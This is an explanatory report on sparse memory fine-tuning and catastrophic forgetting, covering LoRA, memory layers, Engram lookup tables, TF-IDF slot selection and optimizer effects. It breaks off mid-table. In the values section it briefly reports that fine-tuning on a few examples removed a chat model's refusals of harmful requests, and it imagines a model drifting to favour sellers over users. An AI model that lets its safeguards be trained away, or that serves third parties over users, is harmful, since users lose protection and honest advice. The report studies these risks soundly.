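# Sparse memory fine-tuning: does updating a few memory slots keep a language model's knowledge and values stable?

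## Why does further training make a language model forget?

Sparse memory fine-tuning is a method for teaching a language model new things after its main training has ended. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* for models with a memory layer, a large table of stored vectors from which the model reads only a few rows for each word of text. The method changes only the rows that the model reads far more often for the new material than for ordinary text. It is meant to keep the model from losing what it learned earlier, as neural networks tend to do when they train on something new. Whether such a limited update also preserves a model's values, meaning what it tends to pursue, refuse or prioritize, is a separate question that is harder to measure.

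### Weights, gradient steps and the transformer block

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its input. Lin and colleagues used a model with about 1.3 billion weights.

Training adjusts these weights a little at a time. The training program runs a passage through the network and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gave little probability to the token that really came next. It then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. These slopes together form the gradient, and a gradient step moves each weight a small distance against its slope:

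new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The loss on any other passage does not enter the calculation.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that stacks many similar blocks, 22 of them in the model above. Each token enters the stack as a vector, here a list of 2,048 numbers, and this running vector is the residual stream. Inside a block, an attention layer first gathers information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun it stands for. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, with large matrices of weights and a simple non-linear function. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

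stream ← stream + attention output

stream ← stream + feed-forward output

Each block reads the sum of everything earlier blocks have written, so a small change to what block 3 writes reaches every later block. A feed-forward network in this model has about 50 million weights, and every token passes through all of them, whether the text is a recipe or a legal contract. A memory layer replaces one of these networks with a lookup that uses far fewer weights per token.

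### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers often continue training a finished model on a smaller, narrower body of text to give it new knowledge or habits. In full fine-tuning, this further training may change every weight. A popular and cheaper method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and learns small matrices whose product it adds to them. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, write the output of an adapted layer as

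h = W₀x + BAx

where x is the incoming vector, W₀ the original matrix, and A and B the two new ones. A compresses x to r numbers and B expands these back to full size. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 with r = 16, A and B together hold about 66,000 numbers, against 4.2 million in W₀. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins exactly where the original left off.

This makes LoRA's update small but not local, because every token that passes through W₀ also passes through A and B. The added term is guaranteed to be zero only when x has no component along the directions that A picks out. The vectors of ordinary text have much in common, so few tokens are likely to meet this condition. In their comparison, Lin and colleagues attached LoRA to all the attention and feed-forward matrices, which puts an addition in every block. Sliwa and colleagues point out that standard LoRA has no mechanism to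 stop these additions from interfering with the knowledge in W₀.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models by reinforcement, compares the weight changes from LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA's total change to the weights was about a seventh as large, and it left the first and last layers, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, unchanged. In both runs, every weight moved by less than 1 percent of the original weights' standard deviation. Both updates consisted of many tiny shifts, with no distinct set of changed weights. Because these figures come from training by reward, the ratio of seven may not hold when a model learns facts from text.

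### How learning one answer spoils another

Tiny shifts do damage because many answers depend on the same weights. Take a toy model with three weights, w, a and b. It answers question A with w + a and question B with w + b, so both questions use w. The right answers are 2 and 6. Earlier training has set w and a to 1, which gets question A right. The third weight, b, is also 1, so question B comes out as 2. Now train on question B alone, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.25:

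| Step | w | b | Answer to B (should be 6) | Answer to A (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.5 | 3.75 |
| end | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The model was not trained on question A, yet its answer to A ends up wrong by 2 because half of every correction to B went into w. The model could have answered both questions correctly, for example with w = 1, a = 1, b = 5, which gives 2 and 6. Training that alternated between the questions would have reached some such combination.

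For a single layer the size of this side effect has a simple formula, which Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, use to analyse a small network that stores facts. Each fact has a key k, the vector by which the network looks it up. A gradient step on a new fact changes the layer's matrix by −η δ k_newᵀ, where η is the learning rate and δ the slope of the loss at the layer's output. The output for an old fact then moves by

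Δh_old = −η (k_new · k_old) δ

The bracket measures how much the two keys overlap, and if it is zero, the old fact does not change. In the toy model, the keys are (1, 1, 0) for question A and (1, 0, 1) for question B. Their dot product is 1, and the dot product of each key with itself is 2, so A's answer moved half as far as B's. In the network that Palit and colleagues study, all keys share a common component, much as questions in similar wording would, so training on new facts pushes every old fact in the same direction.

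### Catastrophic forgetting and its price

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning rapidly and drastically when they learn something new, as *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it. The word "catastrophic" goes back to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. In their 1989 experiment, described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a small network trained on 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained on 17 sums that involve adding two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100 to 20 percent within five rounds of the new training, to 1 percent after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually.

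This surprised the field. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. Van de Ven's group also stresses that the same network can learn both tasks if training alternates between them, as in the toy model, so a lack of room is not the usual cause of forgetting, though it can become one. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on 17,000 tokens of text per weight and found that it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model that had seen 20 tokens per weight managed both. It is less clear whether larger models forget less. Infinite Faculty's blog essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites findings that larger and pretrained models suffer less interference, while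 *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

French attributed forgetting to overlap between the network's internal representations. His early remedy was to sharpen the network's activity so that only a few units responded strongly to each input. This reduced forgetting considerably, as long as the network did not have too many patterns to learn, but his review also reports that networks with such sparse codes generalized less well to new examples. Sparse memory fine-tuning applies the same idea to a table of a million rows, which raises the same concern about generalization.

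A model that never changes forgets nothing but also learns nothing, a tension called the stability–plasticity dilemma. A figure for forgetting therefore means little without one for learning. Sliwa and colleagues measure learning as the gain in accuracy on the new domain and forgetting as the drop on the old one. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that BERT, an older and much smaller language model, lost 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks when fully fine-tuned on a series of tasks, but only 0.6 with LoRA. Yet full fine-tuning gave the higher final average accuracy, 64.5 percent against 59.5, because LoRA had learned less. LoRA's low rank is a plausible reason. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a result that capturing 90 percent of the variation in a full update would take 10 to 100 times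 the rank of a typical LoRA update.

LoRA does not always reduce forgetting, even when it learns less. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), LoRA and full fine-tuning caused about equal forgetting. When Marek and colleagues trained a model of 205 million weights on mathematical text, LoRA learned less and forgot more. They conclude that the trade-off between learning and forgetting is not inevitable, but depends on spare capacity and on whether the training objective gives the model any signal to keep its old behaviour. Replay provides such a signal by mixing old material, or similar text that the model generates, into the new training data. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing each weight, in proportion to how much that weight seems to matter for earlier tasks.

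### Lost or out of reach

Researchers measure forgetting by giving the model a held-out probe, a test unrelated to the new material, before and after training. While teaching their model trivia facts, Lin and colleagues probed it with questions from web searches (NaturalQuestions), school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), and a task of picking the sensible ending to a short passage (HellaSwag). Scores on such probes fell much less with sparse memory fine-tuning than with full fine-tuning or LoRA.

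A model may still hold knowledge after its score on a probe falls. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people until it answered questions about them almost perfectly, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10 percent. They then briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining could not have taught the answers to the second half, yet accuracy on it returned to nearly 100 percent for the copy from step 150 and to 96 percent for the copy from the end of training.

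Palit and colleagues found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. As it trained on facts about invented people, its recall of facts it already knew collapsed, recovered while training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined. Removing one direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the collapsed recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When the new facts were about real products, recall never recovered on its own, but the same edit still restored most of it. They distinguish a shared shift, which hides old facts and can be undone, from a slow erosion of individual facts, which is a true loss. They tested only one pretrained model and expect the spontaneous recovery to be weaker on real data. French also noted that networks often, though not always, relearn forgotten items very quickly.

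In these cases, training changed how the model used its knowledge more than it changed the knowledge itself. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in a model's behavior. Training on a handful of examples stopped a chat model from refusing harmful requests, and training on another handful restored the refusals.

### Values, and what a forgetting score misses

In this report, a model's values are what it tends to pursue, refuse or prioritize across situations, as shown by its behaviour. This definition doesn't require feelings or convictions. A value change is a lasting shift in those tendencies after an update, including in situations unlike the training material. For example, if a shop trains a model on its refund rules and the model can then quote them, it has learned some facts. But if it also starts putting sellers' interests ahead of users' when they ask for advice about medicine,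 its values have changed.

A forgetting score would not detect that change. The score depends on how well the model answers questions from NaturalQuestions, GSM8K and HellaSwag, and the shop's model could do as well on all three as before. A model might also lose half its trivia and still refuse to help with a poisoning. Marek and colleagues define forgetting broadly, as any change in the model's outputs on earlier data, and they list safety and alignment behaviour among the things that fine-tuning can degrade. By that definition, a value change could count as forgetting if the earlier data included situations in which values show. But their own measurements, like most, use ordinary text and benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and good retention on those is at most weak evidence about values.

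The gap matters more as updates become more frequent. Developers currently freeze a deployed model's weights, so conversations with users don't change them. Transformer considers this a good thing, because bad actors could easily make a model racist if it learned from every conversation. Forgetting is one of the main reasons for keeping the weights fixed. A method that removed it would make constant updating more attractive, regardless of how those updates affected the model's values.

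The word "value" can be confusing here. Papers on memory layers use it for the content of a table row, so when Lin and colleagues write that they "finetune the values of the top t memory slots", they mean the numbers in those rows, not what the model pursues. Attention layers also have "value" weights, and Palit and colleagues call the answer to a fact its value. A plainer term for what a memory row holds is "stored vector".

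## How does a memory layer store and look up information?

A memory layer has a table whose rows, called slots, each hold a key and a stored vector. For each token, the layer finds the few slots whose keys best match the token's vector and adds a mixture of their stored vectors to the residual stream. Attention also matches queries against keys and mixes the corresponding vectors, but it computes those keys and vectors from the text the model is processing. A memory layer's keys and stored vectors are weights, which only training changes.

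### One lookup, step by step

Let x be a token's vector as it arrives at the layer. In the model that Lin and colleagues trained, the lookup runs as follows:

1. **Query.** q = Qx. A learned matrix Q turns x into a query, a vector of the same length as the keys.
2. **Scores.** sᵢ = keyᵢ · q. The score of slot i is the dot product of its key with the query.
3. **Top-k.** The layer keeps the k slots with the highest scores and ignores all others.
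4. **Weights.** wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the k kept slots. This function, the softmax, turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
5. **Mixture.** y = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the stored vector of slot i.
6. **Gate.** output = W₂ᵀ(y ⊙ silu(W₁ᵀx)), with two more learned matrices, W₁ and W₂.
7. **Addition.** stream ← stream + output.

In the gate, ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and silu(z) = z × sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid maps any number to between 0 and 1. This makes silu(z) close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is very negative. The token's own vector therefore determines how much of each number in the mixture passes through, so the same slots can have different effects in different contexts.

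Suppose a table has four slots, k = 2, and the token's vector is x = (2, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that Q, W₁ and W₂ leave their input unchanged, so the query is also (2, 1).

| Slot | Key | Score | Weight | Stored vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.27 | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | none | (2, 2) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | none | (−4, 4) |

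Slots 1 and 2 have the highest scores, and the mixture is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 4) = (2.92, 1.08). The gate multiplies the first number by silu(2) = 1.76 and the second by silu(1) = 0.73, which gives (5.15, 0.79). Adding this result to the token's vector in the residual stream gives (7.15, 1.79).

Slots 3 and 4 do not contribute to the output, so the slope of the loss is exactly zero for every number in their stored vectors, and a gradient step on this token leaves them unchanged. If training on other text changes the stored vector of slot 4, the layer's output for this token stays exactly the same, which LoRA does not guarantee.

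The guarantee covers only one token in one layer. If a neighbouring token reads slot 4, the change can still reach our token through attention in a later block. Changing the keys, or anything in an earlier block, can also alter which slots the token reads.

In practice, a memory layer runs several lookups, called heads, in parallel. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) gave each head its own query network and keys, while all heads read from the same stored vectors and the layer summed their outputs. For the same token, different heads picked almost entirely different slots. Lin and colleagues used four heads that read 32 slots each, so a token reads up to 128 slots out of about a million. Each stored vector has 1,024 numbers, so a token reads at most about 131,000 of the table's roughly one billion numbers, compared with 50 million in the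 feed-forward network that this layer replaced.

### Finding the best slots among a million

Step 2 as written requires a lot of computation, because each head would have to compare its query with a million keys for every token. Earlier designs used an approximate index to speed up the search, but the keys change during training, so the index had to be rebuilt regularly. Lample and colleagues found a way to make the search both fast and exact.

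Their solution, product keys, builds every key out of two halves. The layer stores two tables of 1,024 half-keys. Any half-key from the first table, joined to any half-key from the second, makes the key of one slot, so the two tables address 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 slots. The full keys never exist in memory. The layer splits the query in the same way, into q₁ and q₂, and the score of the slot with half-keys i and j is a sum of two parts:

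score(i, j) = q₁ · cᵢ + q₂ · c′ⱼ

The layer computes each part once per half-key, which takes 2,048 comparisons with vectors of half the length. It then takes the k best half-keys from each table and finds the k best sums among their k × k combinations, which takes 1,024 additions when k = 32. Lample and colleagues estimate that this reduces the computation for a table of this size by a factor of about a thousand.

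This small example has four half-keys in each table and k = 2. The row and column headings are the half-key scores, and the cells are the scores of the 16 slots.

| | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **3** | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **1** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **0** | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The two best slots score 9 and 7, and both lie in the top left corner, where the two best half-keys of each table meet. The top two slots always lie there, because a slot that uses the third-best half-key of the first table scores lower than the two slots that pair the same second half with the best and second-best half-keys. The same argument works for either table and any k, so searching the k × k combinations finds exactly the slots that a full search would find.

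The drawback is that slots share parts of their keys. Each half-key belongs to 1,024 slots, so changing one half-key during training changes how all 1,024 match a query. Sparse memory fine-tuning avoids this by updating only the stored vectors, which slots don't share.

Lample and colleagues tested the layer on 28 billion words of English news. A 12-layer model with one memory layer of 262,144 slots ran twice as fast as a 24-layer model without one and predicted held-out articles slightly better (a perplexity of 13.7 against 14.0, where lower is better).

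### Scaling the table up

The idea then saw little use for several years. Graphics processors are built to multiply large matrices, but a memory layer mostly fetches scattered rows. Mixtures of experts, which are more like ordinary networks, were easier to run at scale. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta returned to memory layers in *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024). Their new code for fetching rows reached 3 terabytes per second, compared with less than 0.4 for the standard routine. Berges and Oğuz later co-wrote the paper on sparse memory fine-tuning, which uses this design.

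They also changed the layer itself, adding the gate in step 6 and making the keys half as long as the stored vectors. They used three memory layers instead of one, spread through the depth of the network and all reading from the same table. The extra layers add no table parameters and let the model read the table at several stages of processing. In their tests on a small model, the training loss fell from 2.11 with one memory layer to 2.06 with three well-spaced ones, but was back at 2.11 with six. Each memory layer removes a feed-forward network, and removing too many hurts the model's performance.

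Their memory tables grew to 64 million slots, or 128 billion parameters, about a hundred times the capacity of earlier memory layers. The table below shows scores for models with a 1.3-billion-parameter base. NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA test recall of facts, and PIQA tests common sense about everyday objects. The first four models need about the same computation per token.

| Model | Total parameters | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
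|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| Three memory layers, 1 million slots | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| Three memory layers, 64 million slots | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2 7B (ten times the training computation) | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

The gains were largest for facts. Compared with the ordinary transformer, the model with the biggest table scored nearly twice as high on TriviaQA and more than twice as high on NaturalQuestions, but gained fewer than five points on PIQA. This comparison favors the memory layer, since the memory models have many more parameters. The mixture of experts is a fairer comparison, although it was coarse, with four experts per layer at this size and one active per token.

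The advantage was smaller with a base model of 8 billion parameters. After a trillion tokens of training, a memory table of 64 billion parameters raised the score on TriviaQA from 63.6 to 68.2 and on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, from 59.7 to 63.0. The score on one of the two coding tests fell slightly. The benefit was larger early in training, which Berges and colleagues take as a sign that memory helps a model learn facts faster. They hoped that sparse updates would lead to less forgetting and to continual learning, but they did not test either.

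### Slots, experts and feed-forward networks

A mixture of experts replaces one feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Lin and colleagues note that a memory layer can be thought of as a mixture with a very large number of very small experts, one per slot. Slots are much smaller than the experts in a model such as the one described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each layer of that model has 384 experts, six of which process each token. Based on the dimensions in the report, each expert has about 35 million weights, while a slot in the layer that Lin and colleagues used has a stored vector of 1,024 numbers.

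This affects how narrowly an update can be targeted. If the load were spread evenly, each of DeepSeek's experts would process one token in 64, and each slot in the memory layer would serve one token in about 8,000. Retraining one expert would therefore affect far more of what the model reads than updating one slot. But the slots are not used evenly. Some serve general purposes such as syntax, so sparse memory fine-tuning has to choose which slots to update among those the model reads when it processes a text.

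A slot also does less than an expert. An expert computes a function, so its output can change in complicated ways with its input, while a slot stores a constant vector that the layer can only weight and gate. PEER, another baseline that Berges and colleagues used, falls between the two because each of its slots holds two vectors that together act as a tiny matrix. On the 1.3-billion-parameter base model, PEER scored 12.3 on NaturalQuestions, compared with 9.8 for a single plain memory layer and 13.7 for Berges and colleagues' improved version. PEER had about 590,000 slots and slightly more parameters in total than the models with a million-slot memory.

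The idea that networks store facts in something like a table predates these scaled-up layers. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed reading the ordinary feed-forward network as a key-value memory. In this view, the first matrix holds keys, each of which detects a pattern in the token's vector, and the second matrix holds what the network adds to the stream when that pattern is present. Later work found individual units that seemed responsible for particular facts, and methods such as ROME used this view to edit single facts directly in the weights.

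Lample and colleagues described their memory layer as a feed-forward network with a very large, sparse hidden layer, and the formulas support this description. In Lin and colleagues' model, all 8,192 hidden units of the feed-forward network can contribute to any token, while at most 128 of the memory layer's roughly one million slots do. If Geva and colleagues' hypothesis is right, a memory layer does the same thing as a feed-forward network, but with only a few addressable slots active for each token.

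### Looking up by recent tokens

A memory layer has to compute a query to choose which slots to read. Conditional memory uses the last few tokens of the text to choose its rows, without a query or the current token's vector. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version of this called Engram, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University.

Their motivation was that transformers use a lot of computation to recognise fixed phrases. In an example from earlier work, a model processes the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the first two layers, its vector for the last token represents Wales as a country. By the fourth layer the vector represents a royal title, and it doesn't represent Diana herself until the sixth. A table indexed by the phrase could supply the representation of Diana in one step.

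Engram first merges tokens that differ only in trivial ways, such as "Apple" and "apple" with a space before it. It then takes the last two tokens, and separately the last three, and puts each group through a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any input into a row number. Eight different hash functions point into eight different tables, so that two phrases that happen to land on the same row in one table will almost never do so in all of them. Joining the rows gives one vector e for the token. A gate then decides how much of it to use:

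α = sigmoid( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

output = α W_V e

Here h is the token's current vector, d is the number of entries in h, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and W_K and W_V are learned matrices. If the retrieved row does not fit the context, α falls towards zero and the row has little effect. The original design also passes the result through a small filter over neighbouring positions before adding it to the residual stream. Cheng and colleagues plotted the gate for sample sentences and found it open at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

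Cheng and colleagues tested the module on a mixture-of-experts model with 27 billion parameters. They removed 17 of the 72 routed experts in each layer and used the freed parameters for an Engram table of 5.7 billion, which kept the total size and the computation per token the same. Most scores rose, including MMLU from 57.4 to 60.4 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, from 50.9 to 55.9. Recall of trivia improved less, from 48.8 to 50.7 on TriviaQA. Berges and colleagues found nearly the reverse with memory layers. Cheng and colleagues attribute their result to the table freeing layers for other work. As evidence, they found that the representations at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

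Cheng and colleagues then switched off Engram in the trained model and changed nothing else. The model kept only 29 to 44 percent of its score on tests of factual knowledge, with the lowest share on TriviaQA. It kept 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. The researchers conclude that the model stores its factual knowledge mainly in Engram.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The model never ran without the module during training, so part of the drop may come from later layers receiving unfamiliar input. Cheng and colleagues give this problem as a reason to look only at these two groups of tests. The comparison model without a table also scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, which shows that a network can learn most of the same facts without one. Still, the experiment establishes that this trained model depends on its table much more for recalling facts than for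 understanding a passage.

The two kinds of lookup have different weaknesses for anyone who wants to update a few rows. With a learned query, two wordings of the same question can lead to the same slots if their vectors are similar. With conditional memory, different words lead to different rows, so an edit made for one phrasing may not take effect for another. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) name this as one of the main difficulties in *EngramEdit*, a method for rewriting facts in such tables. However, the text alone determines which rows conditional memory will read, whereas finding the slots a memory layer will read requires running the model. Some unrelated phrases still share rows, because phrases are hashed into a table with fewer rows than there are possible phrases.

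### Conditional memory in released models

Cai and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, both use conditional memory. DeepSeek confirms this for its model in its own report. The main network has 552 billion parameters, and the Engram tables have another 196 billion, split evenly between two modules, one near the start of the 40 layers and one about a third of the way through. Each module uses the last two, three and four tokens to look up 24 rows of 256 numbers per token, from 24 tables with about 16 million rows each. DeepSeek dropped the filter over neighbouring positions because the small gain did not justify the added complexity, and, to save memory, changed how it trains the tables.

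*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a main network of 125 billion parameters and a single "n-gram embedding layer" (an n-gram is a run of n tokens) with another 51 billion. The Qwen team cites Cheng and colleagues for the idea, alongside earlier work by Google DeepMind. As Cheng and colleagues recommend, the team keeps the tables in the computer's ordinary memory and fetches the rows ahead of time. Cheng and colleagues found that doing this with a table of 100 billion parameters slowed the model by less than 3 percent. The Qwen team also found that a larger set of n-grams kept lowering the training loss, but scores on downstream tests stopped improving.

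Some released models include large lookup tables, though not in the form that Lin and colleagues studied. DeepSeek's model uses ordinary mixture-of-experts layers throughout, with Engram modules added. Neither developer reports a table with learned queries. The experiments on sparse memory fine-tuning used a much smaller research model with a single memory layer in the middle.

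## How does the method choose which slots to change?

Lin and colleagues found that leaving unread slots unchanged does not by itself prevent forgetting, because a batch also reads general-purpose slots. The blog post *continual learning problem*, by one of the researchers, gives an example in which the model might read slots 53, 6111 and 9235 to predict the word after "Barack Obama was". One of these may hold something about Obama, while another may only help to predict what tends to follow "was", so changing it would affect the model's predictions on almost every English text.

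To avoid such general slots, the training program scores every slot afresh for each batch.

### Scoring the slots

Before fine-tuning starts, the program runs the model on a background corpus, a sample of the text on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 random batches of DCLM, the collection of web text on which they had pretrained the model. For each slot, the program counts the batches in which the model reads that slot at least once. These counts don't change during fine-tuning, so developers can store them with the model's weights.

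Each training step then has four parts:

1. Run the batch through the model and count the reads of each slot.
2. Compute each slot's score from this count and the background record.
3. Select the t slots with the highest scores.
4. Take a gradient step on the stored vectors of those t slots. The keys, the other slots and the rest of the network stay frozen.

The score is

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

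where c(i) is the number of times the batch reads slot i, the sum runs over all slots, N is the number of background batches, and n(i) is the number of background batches that read slot i at least once. This is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a formula that search engines use to find the words that characterise a document. The word "the" is frequent in every document, so it gets a low score everywhere. Here, slots take the place of words and batches take the place of documents.

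Take a batch of 64 sequences of 64 tokens each, the size that Lin and colleagues used for single facts. At 128 reads per token, the 4,096 tokens together make 524,288 reads. (In one place, Lin and colleagues give 1,024 per token, which is a slip, since 4 × 32 is 128.) Two slots might then compare as follows, using natural logarithms:

| | Reads in this batch | Share of all reads | Background batches that read it | Logarithm | Score |
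|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General slot | 2,000 | 0.0038 | 990 of 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.00004 |
| Specific slot | 200 | 0.00038 | 3 of 1,000 | 5.52 | 0.0021 |

The specific slot has a tenth of the reads but scores about 55 times as high. If all 1,000 background batches read a slot, its logarithm is zero, and so is its score. The rule then won't choose it ahead of any slot with a positive score, however often the new text reads it.

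The choice of slots depends on the make-up of the batch as much as on the formula. In the fact-learning experiment, each batch contained a single fact from TriviaQA in 64 different wordings. A slot that the model reads at a name shared by every wording gets at least 64 reads, while a slot read only for one turn of phrase may get one or two. Lin and colleagues gave each wording its own sequence, because a model that has just seen one version of a fact can copy the answer when it sees the next. They filled the rest of each sequence with padding tokens and didn't count the padding's reads. The total number of counted reads is therefore lower than 524,288, but this raises every score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking.

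For single facts, Lin and colleagues found that t = 500, about 0.05 percent of the table, was enough for the best performance. In a second experiment, where the model learned from Wikipedia paragraphs, they raised t to 10,000, or about 1 percent, because each batch held more information. Since the method ranks the slots again for every batch, it doesn't require marked boundaries between subjects.

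### Training some rows and only reading the others

The model still has to use every slot that it reads, including those it may not change. Lin and colleagues arrange this with one line of code, which in simplified form is

table ← table × mask + detach(table) − detach(table × mask)

The mask is 1 for each of the t chosen rows and 0 for the others. The detach function returns its input unchanged, but the program treats the result as a constant when it computes slopes. If a number in the memory is 5, the line gives 5 + 5 − 5 = 5 in a chosen row and 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 in any other row, so the layer's output doesn't change. But the slope of the loss can only pass through the first term, which the mask sets to zero outside the chosen rows.

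### Which parts of the rule matter

Lin and colleagues tested simpler versions of the rule on the TriviaQA facts. When they trained every slot that a batch read, the model learned the facts about as well as when they trained only the top t, but it lost more on the held-out probes. Ranking by raw read counts, without the logarithm, also matched the full rule's learning when t was large enough, again with more forgetting. At t = 50, the gap in forgetting widened, and raw counts did worse on the new facts too. The formula would suggest this result, since both rankings include most of the slots that hold the fact when the list is long, but a short list ranked by raw counts includes many general slots instead.

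When all the weights of the model with the memory layer were fine-tuned, its loss on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K rose to 3.87. Sparse memory fine-tuning kept the loss below 1.5. As an average per token, a loss of 3.87 means giving the correct next token a probability of about 2 percent, compared with more than 20 percent for a loss below 1.5. The memory layer therefore didn't protect the model when training could change all the other weights too.

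When Lin and colleagues used the TriviaQA questions as the background corpus, the model learned slightly less and forgot significantly more. The rule then avoided the slots that trivia questions have in common, but could not identify the slots the model needs for other kinds of text.

Using NaturalQuestions as the background worked about as well as using web text. This is a little surprising because NaturalQuestions was also one of the forgetting probes, and a matching background might be expected to protect it better. Lin and colleagues point out that TF-IDF lowers the scores of slots the model reads for many of the questions, whereas a single answer may depend on slots it reads for only one. With 1,000 background batches, the logarithm in the TF-IDF score is 6.9 for a slot read in no batches and 6.2 for a slot read in one, so the rule treats a rarely used slot almost like an unused one.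 They suggest that preserving every answer might require a heavier penalty for any read.

All these comparisons come from one small model learning trivia, so the best value of t and the size of the gaps may differ for other models or tasks.

### The slots that a fact's wordings share

For the model to answer a question after training, the question must read at least one slot that training changed. Lin and colleagues therefore looked at which slots a question and the training sentences have in common. For each fact, they took the slots that the model reads for every paraphrase and also for the question, and called these the fact's core set. It typically held 100 to 500 slots, far fewer than the thousands or tens of thousands that a whole batch reads. They also report the smallest t that let the model answer each question:

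| Question | Core set | Smallest t that sufficed |
|---|---|---|
| How long was the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin banned? | 477 | 25 |
| What was the cat in *Rising Damp* called? | 169 | 25 |
| Who was the first US-born golfer to win the British Open? | 193 | 100 |

The training program can't compute the core set because that would require the questions users will ask later, so it uses the TF-IDF ranking instead. Lin and colleagues marked where in each sentence the model read core slots and where it read the 100 top-ranked slots, and found that the positions generally matched, often at the end of a name. They take this as a sign that the ranking finds the slots that matter for a fact.

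This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on inspecting a sample of sentences by eye. The core set probably also contains slots that the model reads for nearly any English sentence, since these would appear in every paraphrase and in the question. That may be one reason why 25 slots were enough for a fact with a core set of 477. Another possible reason is that a fact is spread over more slots than training needs to change.

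### Why plain gradient steps work better

The mask sets the slopes of all other rows to zero. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic gradient step described earlier, a row whose slopes are zero does not change. Most language model developers instead use an optimizer called AdamW, which adds momentum, step sizes that adapt to each weight, and weight decay, all of which can interfere with sparse updates.

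For every weight w, AdamW keeps a running average m of its slopes g and another, s, of their squares. With the usual settings, and leaving out a correction that matters only early in training, each step is

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

s ← 0.999 s + 0.001 g²

w ← w − η m / √s − η λ w

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay. If the slope is the same at every step, m / √s settles at 1 and the weight moves by η each time. Now take a number in a slot that the method hasn't chosen for a long time, so that m and s have both shrunk to about zero. The method chooses the slot for one batch, with a slope of 1, and then leaves it alone:

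| Step | Slope | m | √s | Movement (ignoring decay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.0316 | 3.2 η |
| 2 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.0316 | 2.8 η |
| 3 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.0316 | 2.6 η |
| All later steps | 0 | falls towards 0 | falls slowly | 23 η in total |

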